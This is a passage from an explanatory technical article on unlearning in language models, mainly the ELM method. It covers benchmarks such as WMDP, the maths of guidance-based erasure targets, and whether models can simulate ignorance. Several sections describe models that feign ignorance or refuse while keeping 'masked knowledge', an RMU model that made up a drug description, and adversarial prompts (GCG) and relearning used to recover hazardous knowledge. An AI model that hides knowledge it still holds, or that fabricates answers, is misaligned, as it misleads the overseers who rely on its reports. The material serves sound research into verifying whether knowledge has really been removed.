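# Erasing concepts by training a language model to match its own ignorant behaviour

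## What an unlearning method aims at, and how its success is judged

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer has, or no longer shows, some chosen knowledge. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn from huge collections of text that contain material somebody may later want removed, such as a private person's details, a novel still under copyright, or technical knowledge that could help in building a weapon. Training a new model without the unwanted text costs so much that researchers mostly try to alter the existing one.

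In one family of methods, a researcher computes how the model would continue a text if it knew nothing about the subject, then trains it to always continue the text that way. Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024) introduced the main example, Erasure of Language Memory (ELM), in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, and tried it on biosecurity, cybersecurity and the Harry Potter novels.

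### Predicting the next token

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at every position it estimates which token comes next. Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk (2026), in *Forget What Comes Next*, describe this in two steps. The model encodes everything so far, the prefix, into a vector of numbers, and a last component, the output head, turns that vector into a prediction. The prediction starts out as one raw score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Exponentiating the logits and dividing by their sum gives probabilities that add up to one:

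$$P(x_t = v \mid x_{<t}) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_w e^{z_w}}$$

Here $x_{<t}$ is the prefix and $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$. After the prefix "Harry's two best friends at Hogwarts are Ron and", a model trained on the novels puts nearly all the probability on "Hermione", whereas a model never trained on them would spread it over many first names.

Training adjusts the model's weights so that its predictions $p$ come closer to a target distribution $q$, the next-token probabilities that training pushes the model toward. The usual measure of the mismatch is cross-entropy:

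$$\mathrm{CE}(q, p) = -\sum_v q(v)\,\log p(v)$$

In ordinary training, $q$ puts all its weight on the token that came next, but it can be any distribution. Suppose the target gives "Hermione" 0.2, "Tom" 0.4 and "Mary" 0.4. A model that predicts 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 has a cross-entropy of about 3.69, and a model that matches the target exactly has about 1.05, the lowest value possible. (Since that minimum is not zero, cross-entropy is a distance only in a loose sense.) The existence of a minimum matters for unlearning because training stops changing the predictions once they equal the target.

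A language model has a stack of layers between its input and its output head. Each layer computes a vector, called an activation, for every token and passes it to the next layer. Some unlearning methods define their goal in terms of these intermediate activations instead of the final probabilities.

Many methods also leave the original weights unchanged and train a low-rank adapter (LoRA), the product of two thin matrices, which is added to a weight matrix. A 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix has about 16.8 million entries, while a rank-8 adapter for it has only 65,536 numbers to train.

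The researcher needs a forget set of texts about the concept to erase and a retain set of texts on which the model's behaviour should stay the same. A typical loss adds a forget term to a weighted retain term. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) used biology papers and GitHub documents on computer security as forget sets, and Wikitext, a corpus of Wikipedia articles, as the retain set. They had also gathered retain texts from biology and computing, but their method worked better with a retain set very different from the forget set, because training on texts close to the erased subject risks teaching it to the model again. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) still pairs WMDP's texts with Wikitext.

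### The missing target

The ideal result of unlearning is generally agreed in principle. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, describe it as a model retrained on everything except the forget set. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, would reserve the term "machine unlearning" for methods that aim to produce a model indistinguishable from the retrained one. Lowering a model's competence in hazardous biology would then need another name, because it does not correspond to deleting any well-defined part of the training data.

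The objection is strong for a concept like Harry Potter. The novels are easy to list, but a model also learns about Hogwarts from reviews, fan fiction, encyclopedia entries and jokes, and someone has to decide which of these count. *The Erasure Illusion* (2025) separates data-level unlearning, which undoes the effect of particular training examples, from knowledge-level unlearning, which removes whatever a model could learn or derive from them. Concept erasure is the second kind, and its ideal model is partly undefined and would take a lot of compute to train. Papers on concept erasure, including ELM, still use the word "unlearning".

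Without a retrained model to copy, the simplest move is to run training backwards. Ordinary training is gradient descent on the prediction loss, and gradient ascent raises that loss on the forget set instead, in the hope of undoing what the model learned there. In symbols, the method minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{GA} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_{forget}}\left[\log P(y \mid x)\right]$$

where $y$ is the text to forget and $x$ what comes before it. As the probability of $y$ goes to zero, its logarithm goes to minus infinity, so this loss has no minimum. Zhang and colleagues show the consequence on a small classifier: even after the probability of the correct label has dropped to almost nothing, the gradient keeps a constant size, and every further step moves the model as far as the last one did. On TOFU, a benchmark of invented authors' biographies, general ability quickly fell to zero under gradient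 ascent. The measured quality of forgetting rose briefly and then fell too, and the output turned into gibberish.

Negative preference optimization (NPO) uses a loss with a lower bound, so training pushes a text's probability down less and less once the text has become much less likely than it was under the original model. This makes the output more sensible. But NPO treats each forget text as a rejected answer without a preferred answer, so it too specifies only what to move away from.

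Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues published together with the WMDP benchmark, works on activations. The researcher picks a layer, draws one random vector $u$ of length one and keeps it fixed. For every token of a forget text, training pushes the layer's activation toward $c \cdot u$, where $c$ is a scaling factor. For every token of a retain text it holds the activation close to its original value:

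$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{forget}\,\lVert h(t) - c\,u \rVert^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{retain}\,\lVert h(t) - h_0(t) \rVert^2$$

Here $h(t)$ is the new activation for token $t$, $h_0(t)$ is the original one, and $\alpha$ is the weight on keeping activations close to their original values. The scrambled activations are meant to be of little use to later layers. The method works as measured by benchmark scores. On Zephyr-7B, an open chat model with seven billion parameters, accuracy on WMDP's biology questions dropped from 63.7% to 31.2%, while accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%.

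RMU's target is the vector $c \cdot u$, but nobody has chosen what text a model steered toward it should produce. Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, argue theoretically that this steering lowers the model's confidence in each token and so leads to wrong or nonsensical answers. Gu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearners Can Lie*, report that when asked about Vioxx, a painkiller withdrawn for its risks to the heart, an RMU model made up a description of the drug and an NPO model produced strings of repeated tokens. Gandikota and colleagues criticize earlier methods in general for proceeding "without a clear target for the model's modified behavior."

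One could write the target by hand. Zhang and colleagues mention the two usual options: plausible but false information, and a plain "I don't know". Plausible false information takes a lot of crafting, and "I don't know" works much better as an answer to a question than in the middle of a paragraph, where the model still has to predict some next token.

A self-conditioned target is computed from the original model's own predictions or activations under a condition that makes the model act uninformed. In the simplest version, the researcher puts a novice prompt (a sentence saying that someone ignorant of the subject wrote the text) before a passage from the forget set and records the model's next-token probabilities. The researcher then trains a copy of the model, the student, on the same passage without the prompt, using cross-entropy to pull its predictions toward those recorded from the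 original model, the teacher. The target covers every token in the passage and should be readable text, since a working language model produced it. ELM also uses an expert prompt and shifts the target away from what a specialist would write.

### What each test can show

Gandikota and colleagues judge erasure by three criteria. Innocence means that the model shows no trace of the concept. Seamlessness means that it writes fluent text when the concept comes up, and acts "like it has never heard of it". Specificity means that its other abilities survive. No single number measures all three. According to the survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026), changing the recovery tests or how scores are combined can change how methods compare.

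**WMDP** (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) is the usual test of innocence. Li and colleagues had experts write four-choice questions on biology, computer security and chemistry that are close to hazardous knowledge but leave out its most sensitive parts. The first release had 4,157 questions, and the ICML 2024 version of *The WMDP Benchmark* has 3,668. The model's answer is whichever of the letters A, B, C and D has the highest logit, and guessing scores 25%.

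A high score after unlearning shows that knowledge remains. A score near 25% is harder to interpret, since a model that can no longer handle multiple-choice questions would also score about 25%. A score far below 25% would be suspicious, because a model can reliably avoid right answers only if it can still identify them. A real novice with some general education might also score above chance by eliminating wrong answers. Yoon and colleagues make a similar point about retrained models, which may still give partly correct answers about texts they were never trained on.

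Most papers measure specificity with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects, and MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn conversations. Gandikota and colleagues had GPT-4o grade the MT-Bench replies. Both tests detect broad damage but miss damage close to the erased concept unless researchers check each subject separately. For example, RMU barely changed the MMLU average, but Li and colleagues found large drops in virology and computer security, where most questions are harmless. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) therefore adds a set of benign questions closely related to the unlearned material.

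Reverse perplexity (R-PPL) is the measure of seamlessness. Gandikota and colleagues prompt the edited model with WMDP questions, let it write up to 500 tokens, and have a second, independent model (Llama 3.1 8B) score how surprising the text is:

$$\text{R-PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P_{second}(y_t \mid y_{<t})\right)$$

Here $y_1, \dots, y_T$ are the tokens of the generated text. People read a lower value as a sign of more fluent text. Gibberish scores badly, as it should, but dull or repetitive text can score very well, and the measure does not account for truth or relevance. In the paper's own results, RMU lowered the R-PPL of Llama 3 8B from 9.1 to 4.1, an apparent gain in fluency, while MMLU fell from 62.1 to 40.1 and MT-Bench from 5.6 to 3.9. I would not draw conclusions from a small difference in R-PPL.

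A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on one layer's activations to test whether the right answer can be read from them. Li and colleagues used probes because a model might keep its knowledge and merely refuse to answer. They trained the probes on half of the WMDP questions and tested them on the other half, layer by layer. On RMU models the probes did only slightly better than chance. Although a successful probe is good evidence that the information is present, a failed one doesn't rule out that a more complex classifier could read it, or that the knowledge sits in the weights and no longer reaches the activations. Li and colleagues take the result as a sign that RMU does more than hide information, but they grant that it may obfuscate more than it unlearns, since it changes only three layers.

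Adversarial prompts are inputs optimized or worded to get an answer the model would otherwise withhold. If one succeeds, the model still has the knowledge, but the knowledge may remain even when an attack fails. Using an automatic search method called GCG, Li and colleagues got the original Yi-34B model to answer within 50 steps, while the RMU version produced only gibberish in 2,500. They tried only two questions, each from a different field. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* reports the highest accuracy over a varied set of attacks, which is sensible because an attacker needs only one that works.

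Relearning is further training that brings erased knowledge back, and its speed serves as a test of removal. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) defines what such a test is after. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. Imagine a world in which the right answer was 1949, and train and unlearn a model there too. If unlearning removed the fact, the weights in the two worlds should not differ in any predictable way. Formally, the mutual information between the unlearned weights $U(\theta)$ and the answer $Y$ is zero:

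$$I(U(\theta); Y) = 0$$

Checking this directly would take many training runs in both worlds, so researchers retrain the unlearned model a little and see which facts return. A model that never knew a fact can also learn it from a text that states it. Fast relearning is therefore evidence that the knowledge survived only if the unlearned model relearns faster than such a model, or if the facts that return were neither in the new training texts nor derivable from them. Slow relearning is weaker evidence that the knowledge is gone, since different texts or training settings might have worked faster.

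### Not knowing, declining and feigning

A model that does not answer a question may lack the answer, decline to give it, or write what an ignorant writer would while the answer remains in its weights. It can be impossible to tell which from a single reply.

Sun, Manakul and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation*, say a model doesn't know a fact when it is as unsure of it as a model trained without it. Their example is the birthplace of the historian Wilhelm Wattenbach, who was born in Rantzau. An open question about his birthplace does little to show whether the fact was removed or only covered up by other facts, since "Berlin" and "I don't know" both avoid the right answer. If it was only covered up, the model should still say yes when asked whether he was born in Rantzau, and should still pick Rantzau from a list. A model without the fact should spread its probability almost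 evenly over the list. This check is useful, but less so for Sun and colleagues' own method, which trains the model to give even probabilities on multiple-choice questions, so an even spread is partly a direct result of that training.

A model that declines to answer is following a policy and may still know the answer, even if it claims ignorance. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) lists stock replies for training, including "That hasn't been included in my training data", which a model can learn to say whether or not it is true. Sun and colleagues count refusals as a sign of unlearning, but Gu and colleagues found that one method of training on "I don't know" replies produced many refusals while the model kept much of the knowledge, which they call masked knowledge. One of their checks repeats the question and counts how many refusals remain. Another replaces the "I don't know" option in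 a multiple-choice question with a remark about the weather in California. Models trained by gradient ascent often chose the option in that position whatever it said, and their rate of choosing "I don't know" or its replacement fell toward chance when the researchers shuffled the positions.

*Refusal Steering* (2025) defines feigned ignorance as pretending not to know well-established facts in order to avoid a topic. This definition suggests a motive, but unlearning research can apply the term without one, to any model whose output looks uninformed while the information is still recoverable. Such a model would be on the lowest of the three levels in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), behavioural suppression, below weakened internal representations and true forgetting.

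This distinction matters especially for self-conditioned targets, because the teacher only imitates ignorance. It was trained on the Harry Potter novels, and the novice prompt makes it write as though it had not been. A student that matches the teacher's predictions may have lost the knowledge, or it may have learned to imitate ignorance without the prompt. Cross-entropy on the forget set is the same in both cases, so a low training loss doesn't show which one occurred.

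## How ELM turns a novice and an expert prompt into a target

Copying the predictions that a model makes after a novice prompt can leave the fact in place. As an illustration, suppose that only the tokens "Hermione", "his" and "Sarah" can follow "Harry's best friends are Ron and". Without a novice prompt, the model might give them probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. With a novice prompt saying that the author has never read the novels, the probabilities might become 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. A student model that copied these novice predictions perfectly would still give "Hermione" the highest probability.

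ELM adds another prediction, made after an expert prompt, which might give the tokens probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05. Comparing this with the prediction made after the novice prompt shows which tokens reveal knowledge of the books. ELM then shifts the original prediction away from those tokens by an amount the researcher chooses.

### A prefix as a class label

Gandikota and colleagues start by reversing next-token prediction. They use the language model to estimate how probable it is that a particular prefix came before a given text. If the prefix is "The following text was written by someone who has never read Harry Potter", this probability separates texts that a novice would plausibly write from those that a novice would not. The language model then works as a classifier, with the prefix as a class label.

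Nobody has to train this classifier, because Bayes' rule gets it out of ordinary next-token probabilities. Write $c_+$ for the novice prompt, $c_-$ for the expert prompt, $x_{<t}$ for the passage so far and $v$ for a candidate next token. Then

$$P(c_+ \mid x_{<t}, v) = P(c_+ \mid x_{<t}) \cdot \frac{P(v \mid x_{<t}, c_+)}{P(v \mid x_{<t})}$$

The left side is the probability that a novice is writing, once $v$ has appeared. The first factor on the right is the same probability before $v$ appeared, so it doesn't depend on which token comes next. The same equation holds for $c_-$, and dividing one by the other cancels the unprompted prediction $P(v \mid x_{<t})$:

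$$\frac{P(c_+ \mid x_{<t}, v)}{P(c_- \mid x_{<t}, v)} = \frac{P(c_+ \mid x_{<t})}{P(c_- \mid x_{<t})} \cdot \frac{P(v \mid x_{<t}, c_+)}{P(v \mid x_{<t}, c_-)}$$

So each token multiplies the odds that a novice is writing by the ratio of its probability after the novice prompt to its probability after the expert prompt. Both probabilities can be computed by running the model on the passage twice, once after each prompt.

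In the Harry Potter example, the unprompted prediction happens to be a weighted average of the other two, with weight ¼ on the novice and ¾ on the expert (for "Hermione", ¼ × 0.40 + ¾ × 0.80 = 0.70). We can therefore treat it as the prediction of a reader who puts the odds of a novice author at 1 to 3. If the next word is "Hermione", the ratio of the novice's probability to the expert's is 0.40/0.80 = 0.5, so the odds fall to 1 to 6. If it is "Sarah", the ratio is 0.25/0.05 = 5, so the odds rise to 5 to 3.

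A real model's unprompted prediction need not be an average of its prompted ones, because nothing in its training forces it to be. When it isn't, the predictions don't correspond to any consistent set of beliefs about the author. In the abstract of the NeurIPS 2025 version, Gandikota and colleagues call the procedure "introspective classification", though it only involves running one model on the same passage with different sentences in front.

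### The target formula

ELM's target multiplies the original prediction by the novice-to-expert ratio, raised to a power:

$$P_{target}(v) = \frac{1}{Z}\, P(v \mid x_{<t}) \left( \frac{P(v \mid x_{<t}, c_+)}{P(v \mid x_{<t}, c_-)} \right)^{\eta}$$

Dividing by $Z$, the sum of the unnormalised values over the whole vocabulary, makes the target probabilities add up to one. The prior odds from the previous equation are the same for every token, so they cancel in this division. The exponent η is the erasure strength. At η = 0 the target is the original prediction, and as η grows the ratio influences the target more relative to the original prediction.

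In logarithms the formula is a sum, which makes it easy to compute. The frozen teacher reads the passage without a prompt, with the novice prompt and with the expert prompt, and the three sets of logits combine as

$$z_{target} = z + \eta\,(z_{+} - z_{-})$$

Converting these logits to probabilities in the usual way gives the target.

For η = 1 in the example, "Hermione" gets 0.70 × 0.5 = 0.35, "his" gets 0.20 × 2.33 = 0.47 and "Sarah" gets 0.10 × 5 = 0.50. Dividing each by their sum, about 1.32, gives probabilities of 0.27, 0.35 and 0.38. For η = 2, the ratios are squared before multiplying.

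| Distribution | Hermione | his | Sarah |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no prompt | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| After the novice prompt | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| After the expert prompt | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| ELM target, η = 1 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| ELM target, η = 2 | 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.66 |
| ELM target, η = 5 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.96 |

At η = 1, Hermione has already dropped from first place to last. The target there is the novice's prediction multiplied by the original-to-expert ratio and normalised, so it would match the novice's prediction only if the unprompted model's predictions were already identical to the expert's. By η = 5, the target puts nearly all its probability on Sarah as the friend's name, though someone who hadn't read the books wouldn't be that sure of the name.

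A standard result in optimisation gives η a more exact meaning. The target is the distribution $q$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{v \sim q}\left[\log \frac{P(v \mid x_{<t}, c_+)}{P(v \mid x_{<t}, c_-)}\right] - \frac{1}{\eta}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\|\, P(\cdot \mid x_{<t})\big)$$

The first term rewards tokens that are more likely under the novice prompt than under the expert prompt. The second term penalizes departures from the model's original prediction, measured by KL divergence and weighted by 1/η. The novice prediction appears only in the ratio, and no term rewards staying close to it.

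ELM also applies the formula one token at a time. Applied to whole passages, the formula would favour even a neutral-looking token if it led to novice-like sentences later on. The token-by-token version misses this effect, but it's a reasonable shortcut because scoring every possible continuation would be impossible. As a result, the target is built from separate token choices rather than from how one imagined novice would write a whole passage.

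### Where the formula comes from

The formula goes back to image generators. A diffusion model makes a picture by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at a time, while a network predicts which part of the current picture is noise. Dhariwal and Nichol had found that the results fitted their labels better if a separately trained image classifier nudged each step. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, got rid of the extra classifier. They trained one network to work both with and without a label, by dropping the label at random during training, and used the difference between its two predictions instead:

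$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon(z, c) + w\,[\epsilon(z, c) - \epsilon(z)]$$

Here $z$ is the noisy picture, $c$ the label, $\epsilon$ the predicted noise and $w$ the strength of guidance. This relies on the same use of Bayes' rule, since the probability of the label given the picture is proportional to $p(z \mid c)/p(z)$.

Two points in that paper matter for ELM. On a toy problem with three clusters of points, raising the strength moved each class's probability away from the other classes and concentrated most of it in a smaller region, making samples more typical of their class and less varied. Ho and Salimans also warned that a classifier made by inverting a generative model may be poor, particularly when the generative model is somewhat wrong. ELM's ratio has the same problem, because it can only be as good as the model's separate imitations of a novice and an expert.

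Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, carried the method over to language models. This needed no special training, since a language model can read a text with or without the prompt in front of it. Their rule for the next token, before normalising, is

$$\log \hat{P}(v) = \log P(v \mid x_{<t}) + \gamma\,[\log P(v \mid x_{<t}, c) - \log P(v \mid x_{<t})]$$

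At γ = 1 this is ordinary prompting, and above 1 it exaggerates whatever the prompt changes. The prediction under a negative prompt, which describes what to move away from, can replace the unprompted prediction. ELM's formula is nearly the same, with the novice prompt as the positive prompt and the expert prompt as the negative one. But ELM adds the difference between their predictions to the unprompted prediction, while the negative-prompt rule adds it to the prediction under the negative prompt.

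In one test of negative prompts, Sanchez and colleagues used a chatbot's default instruction as the negative prompt and an edited version, such as one asking for a sad response, as the positive prompt. People comparing the outputs found that guidance helped the chatbot follow the edited instruction, most clearly at γ = 3, where they preferred the guided answer 75% of the time. From γ = 4, the answers began to lose their relevance to the user's question. The useful range was lower for a set of Python programming problems, of which a two-billion-parameter model solved 19.5% at the first attempt without guidance, 20.9% at γ = 1.5 and 16.5% at γ = 2. Guidance also made the model spread probability less evenly across possible next tokens, lowering the average entropy of its predictions from 5.4 to 4.7.

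All of this happens while the model is generating, so anyone who runs the model can leave it out. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, made the guided prediction into a training target instead, in order to take a concept such as an artist's style out of an image generator. They kept one copy of the network frozen and trained another. For each half-finished picture, the frozen copy predicted the noise with the concept's name and without it, and the trained copy learned to match

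$$\epsilon_{target} = \epsilon(x_t) - \eta\,[\epsilon(x_t, c) - \epsilon(x_t)]$$

when it was given the concept's name. The minus sign reverses the guidance. In terms of probabilities, the target is $P(x)/P(c \mid x)^{\eta}$, so a picture loses probability to the extent that the model recognises the concept in it. The half-finished pictures came from the model that was being trained, which meant that the researchers needed only a name and no images.

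Reverse guidance gives the model a concept to avoid but no alternative to move toward. *GEM* (2026), a later paper on image generators, contrasts it with anchor methods. An "anchor" is a harmless prompt chosen to replace an unsafe one, and the student learns to respond to the unsafe prompt as the teacher responds to the anchor. ELM uses both approaches at once, because copying a novice is an anchor method in this sense and avoiding an expert is reverse guidance.

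In the Potter example, using both the novice and the expert moves the target much further at the same η than avoiding the expert alone. If the target avoids only the expert, the ratio for each token is the original probability divided by the expert's, or 0.875, 1.33 and 2. At η = 1 the target probabilities are 0.57, 0.25 and 0.19, and Hermione remains the most likely token until η reaches about 2.4. The shift is small because the unprompted model already writes much like an expert on this passage. Putting the novice's probability in the numerator spreads the ratios further apart.

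On their project page, Gandikota and colleagues suggest that $c_+$ can describe either a novice in the subject or an expert in a harmless neighbouring one. For Harry Potter, this could be an expert in Victorian novels, who would write as fluently as a Potter expert, so the ratio would reflect less of the difference between good and clumsy prose. A specialist in children's fantasy would be a bad choice because they would have read the books, so the ratio for "Hermione" would be close to one.

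### What happens at a strength of 500

In the July 2025 revision, Gandikota and colleagues settle on η = 500 for their experiments. They tried different strengths, adapter ranks and layers, and found that lower values of η had less effect on both the erased knowledge and general benchmark scores.

That is far outside the range in the related work. In the 2023 diffusion paper, Gandikota and colleagues erased nudity at three strengths and measured how well a classifier could still recognise ordinary objects in the model's pictures:

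| Strength | Nudity cases erased | Loss of accuracy on ordinary objects |
|---|---|---|
| η = 1 | 83% | 7% |
| η = 3 | 88% | 14% |
| η = 10 | 92% | 34% |

Raising the strength from 1 to 10 removed nine more percentage points of the unwanted pictures but did almost five times as much damage elsewhere. *Obliviate* (2026) is a closer comparison, because it uses negative guidance to train image generators that predict a picture token by token, as a language model predicts text. One of these, Liquid, had the best balance at a strength of 2 to 3. On another, EMU3-GEN, stronger guidance erased more but noticeably harmed image quality. A third, Janus-Pro, worked best at a higher range, with diminishing returns. Strengths don't transfer directly between kinds of model, but a difference of more than a hundredfold needs some explanation.

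The discussion below assumes that the code implements the formula exactly as printed. The target would be milder if the code capped the ratio, rescaled the log-probabilities or varied η along the passage.

With η = 500, the odds of "Sarah" against "his" in the example are

$$\frac{0.10}{0.20} \times \left(\frac{5}{2.33}\right)^{500} \approx 10^{165}$$

and the odds against "Hermione" are about $10^{499}$. All but a vanishing part of the probability is on one token. The original prediction has practically no influence any more, because the KL term now costs one five-hundredth of what it costs at η = 1.

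With a full vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, the token that dominates at large η may not even be a name. Suppose the example also included a rare fragment with an original probability of 0.00001 and a novice-to-expert ratio of 6. Its probability is negligible at η = 2, but it overtakes "Sarah" above about η = 51 and has nearly all the probability at η = 500. Yet the model would originally have produced it once in a hundred thousand tries, and hardly more often with the novice prompt. The fragment dominates because of a ratio between two tiny probabilities, and there is no particular reason to trust a model's estimate of such a ratio.

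Sanchez and colleagues provide some evidence of what tokens with extreme ratios look like. They prompted a model with a sentence about a dragon flying over Paris and, at each step, ranked the whole vocabulary by how much the prompt raised each token's log-probability. Words like "dragon" and "wings" came near the top, but so did fragments such as "ukong" and "rium". This is only a hint, because they compared a prompt with no prompt rather than a novice prompt with an expert one. At the strengths they used for generation, such fragments do little harm because the model's ordinary prediction keeps their probability low, but at a strength of 500 it no longer does.

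A target this sharp also changes what the student learns. A soft target can teach uncertainty by spreading the probability over many names. When one token has all the weight, cross-entropy reduces to the ordinary training loss, with the token of the largest ratio as the "correct" continuation. The target is then a confident wrong answer, which doesn't count as ignorance by the standard of Sun and colleagues because they require real uncertainty.

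Gandikota and colleagues acknowledge part of this. They note that the generated text sometimes lacks semantic coherence, and suggest that the change to the probabilities "may be overly aggressive in some cases." They also train the model with a separate loss for fluency. A small adapter can't follow a target that jumps from one odd token to another as the context changes, so it may well learn an average of many sharp targets. The trained model's predictions can therefore be much softer than the target's, and the arithmetic above describes only what the loss rewards.

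A strength of η = 500 may work because switching between the two prompts barely changes the prediction at most positions. Suppose the log-ratios in the example were 250 times smaller, so that the novice prompt made "Hermione" only 0.3% less likely than the expert prompt did, and "Sarah" only 0.6% more likely. Then η = 500 would give the same target as η = 2 does in the table: 0.05, 0.29 and 0.66. If most positions are like that, 500 is a moderate setting for them and an extreme one wherever the prompts make a real difference. This is a guess that could be tested by plotting the log-ratios over a forget set.

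Multiplying by η = 500 would cause a numerical problem. Many language models compute in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format in which neighbouring values between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart. If two logits in that range differ by one rounding step, multiplying that difference by 500 changes the odds by a factor of about $10^{27}$. Rounding error could therefore determine the target token where the prompts have almost no effect. Computing the logits in a more precise format or using a smaller η would avoid this.

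### Where the two prompts fail to separate

Two weaknesses follow from the formula by reasoning alone, without any experiment on ELM.

ELM erases nothing where the novice and the expert make the same predictions. The ratio of their probabilities is then one for every token, and it stays one however large η is, so the target is the model's original prediction. For example, many people who have never read the book can complete "Harry Potter and the Philosopher's". If the model gives "Stone" the same probability after both prompts, training on that token preserves the fact, because any drift away from "Stone" raises the loss.

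The difference between novice and expert predictions can also strengthen an association with the concept being erased. After "My favourite character in the series is", a novice would probably choose the most famous name, whereas an expert might choose among dozens of minor characters. Suppose "Harry" has a probability of 0.40 without a prompt, 0.60 for the novice and 0.30 for the expert, and treat all other tokens as one. At η = 2, the target gives "Harry" a probability of 0.89. Erasing the novels would thus strengthen the link between the series and its hero's name. Whether that counts as a failure depends on what one wants erased, because ELM removes only the knowledge that distinguishes an expert from a novice.

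Something similar seems to have happened when Gandikota and colleagues erased ten kinds of object from an image generator in 2023. The share of pictures that a classifier assigned to the erased kind fell from 78.2% to 12.6% on average, but for churches it fell only from 73.8% to 54.2%. The edited model stopped drawing the crosses but kept drawing the buildings, so here too the contrast mostly removed the most distinctive feature. The parallel isn't exact, because that method contrasted the concept with no concept at all.

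The ratio also mixes differences in knowledge with differences in style. A novice prompt may make hedges, short words and spelling mistakes more likely, along with wrong names. ELM multiplies all of these differences by the same η, so the target is "um" if "um" has a higher ratio than any invented name.

The other weakness is that the text after the novice prompt can counteract it. ELM computes its targets on passages from the forget set, whose writers know the subject. In the Harry Potter experiment, the passages came from the novels. By the middle of a passage, the model has read a paragraph of evidence that contradicts the prompt's claim that the author is ignorant.

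The odds equation gives a rough idea of how quickly the text could outweigh the novice prompt. Suppose the prompt sets the odds that the author is a novice at 99 to 1, and each telling word is twice as probable from an expert as from a novice, as "Hermione" was in the example. After six such words the odds are 99 to 64. After seven they are 99 to 128, so the author is more likely to be an expert, and after ten they are about 1 to 10. A model that weighed the evidence this way would by then continue the passage much as an expert would, despite the prompt. Gandikota and colleagues cut their training texts to at most 700 characters, a little over a hundred words of English, which keeps the prompt fairly near. But a hundred words from the novels can easily contain seven names or spells that a novice wouldn't know.

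As the novice's predictions approach the expert's, the ratio approaches one and the target returns to the original prediction. The erasing signal would then be strongest at the start of a passage and weakest near the end, where the model has the most context and its predictions are most specific. A large η partly offsets this by amplifying the remaining difference, but it amplifies noise and style by the same factor. The problem should be smaller in the text that ELM generates for its fluency loss, because the guided model also wrote the preceding words in that text.

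The formula is the same either way, but how much of this happens in practice depends on whether a model treats the prompt as evidence about the author, which later text can outweigh, or as an instruction to keep following.

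## Whether a model can play someone who does not know

A self-conditioned target can be no more ignorant than the behaviour it comes from, so ELM relies on the model's ability to act as though it didn't know a subject. People who use models for forecasting, surveys and teaching need the same ability, and some have measured it. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a model cannot "unknow" expert methods, which still shape its reasoning when a prompt tells it to act like a novice. Most of the experiments support this, although some recent commercial models do much better on one test.

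### Forecasting events that have already happened

Testing a model's forecasts usually means waiting for the events to happen. A quicker way is to ask about past events and tell the model to ignore what it has learned since. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested whether this works. They gave nine models 477 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and told them to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023. For 201 of the questions, the outcome came before any of the models' training data ended, so every model had probably seen it. The outcomes of the other 276 came after all the models' training data ended. A model that followed the instruction perfectly should do about equally well on both sets.

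The models had better Brier scores on the questions whose answers they had seen. The Brier score is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), so lower is better. The instruction closed 48% of the gap between the two sets. It worked best on business questions, where it closed 91% of the gap, and worst on politics, where it closed 33%. Li and colleagues suspect that knowledge of heavily reported events is harder to suppress. If so, Harry Potter should be a hard case for a novice prompt, since few subjects get more coverage.

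One of their examples is the question of whether any new country would join NATO in 2023. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave this a probability of 1.00, with the explanation that the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments had already ratified the accession, though they had not done so by the date in the instruction.

Metaculus users found the two sets of questions about equally hard, scoring 0.232 and 0.243 in the first two weeks of each question. But the later questions lie at least two years beyond January 2023, compared with at most sixteen months for the earlier ones, so even a model that followed its instructions perfectly might do somewhat worse on them. Comparing models on identical questions avoids this problem. On questions from the last quarter of 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered the period, scored 0.136, which is better than the 0.204 scored by GPT-5.1, whose data ended in September.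 DeepSeek did slightly worse than GPT-5.1 on questions that neither had seen, so the gap isn't explained by DeepSeek being a better forecaster overall. This comparison covers only one pair of models, but it is the clearest evidence of a leak in the study.

Li and colleagues then asked the models to reason step by step before answering. Without the date instruction, this made forecasts worse on the old questions and better on the new ones, perhaps because it interrupted direct recall of the outcome. With the instruction, reasoning made little difference. An automatic check found about 98% of the written reasoning free of references to later events, yet the forecasts still benefited from knowledge of those events. When the models reasoned first, the three trained specifically for reasoning had a wider gap than the other six (0.097 against 0.067), even though their reasoning appeared to contain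 slightly fewer such references.

For unlearning, reading what a model writes after a novice prompt is therefore a poor way to check the prompt. A self-conditioned target consists of probabilities, which can carry knowledge that never appears in the text.

### Rating a product one has never heard of

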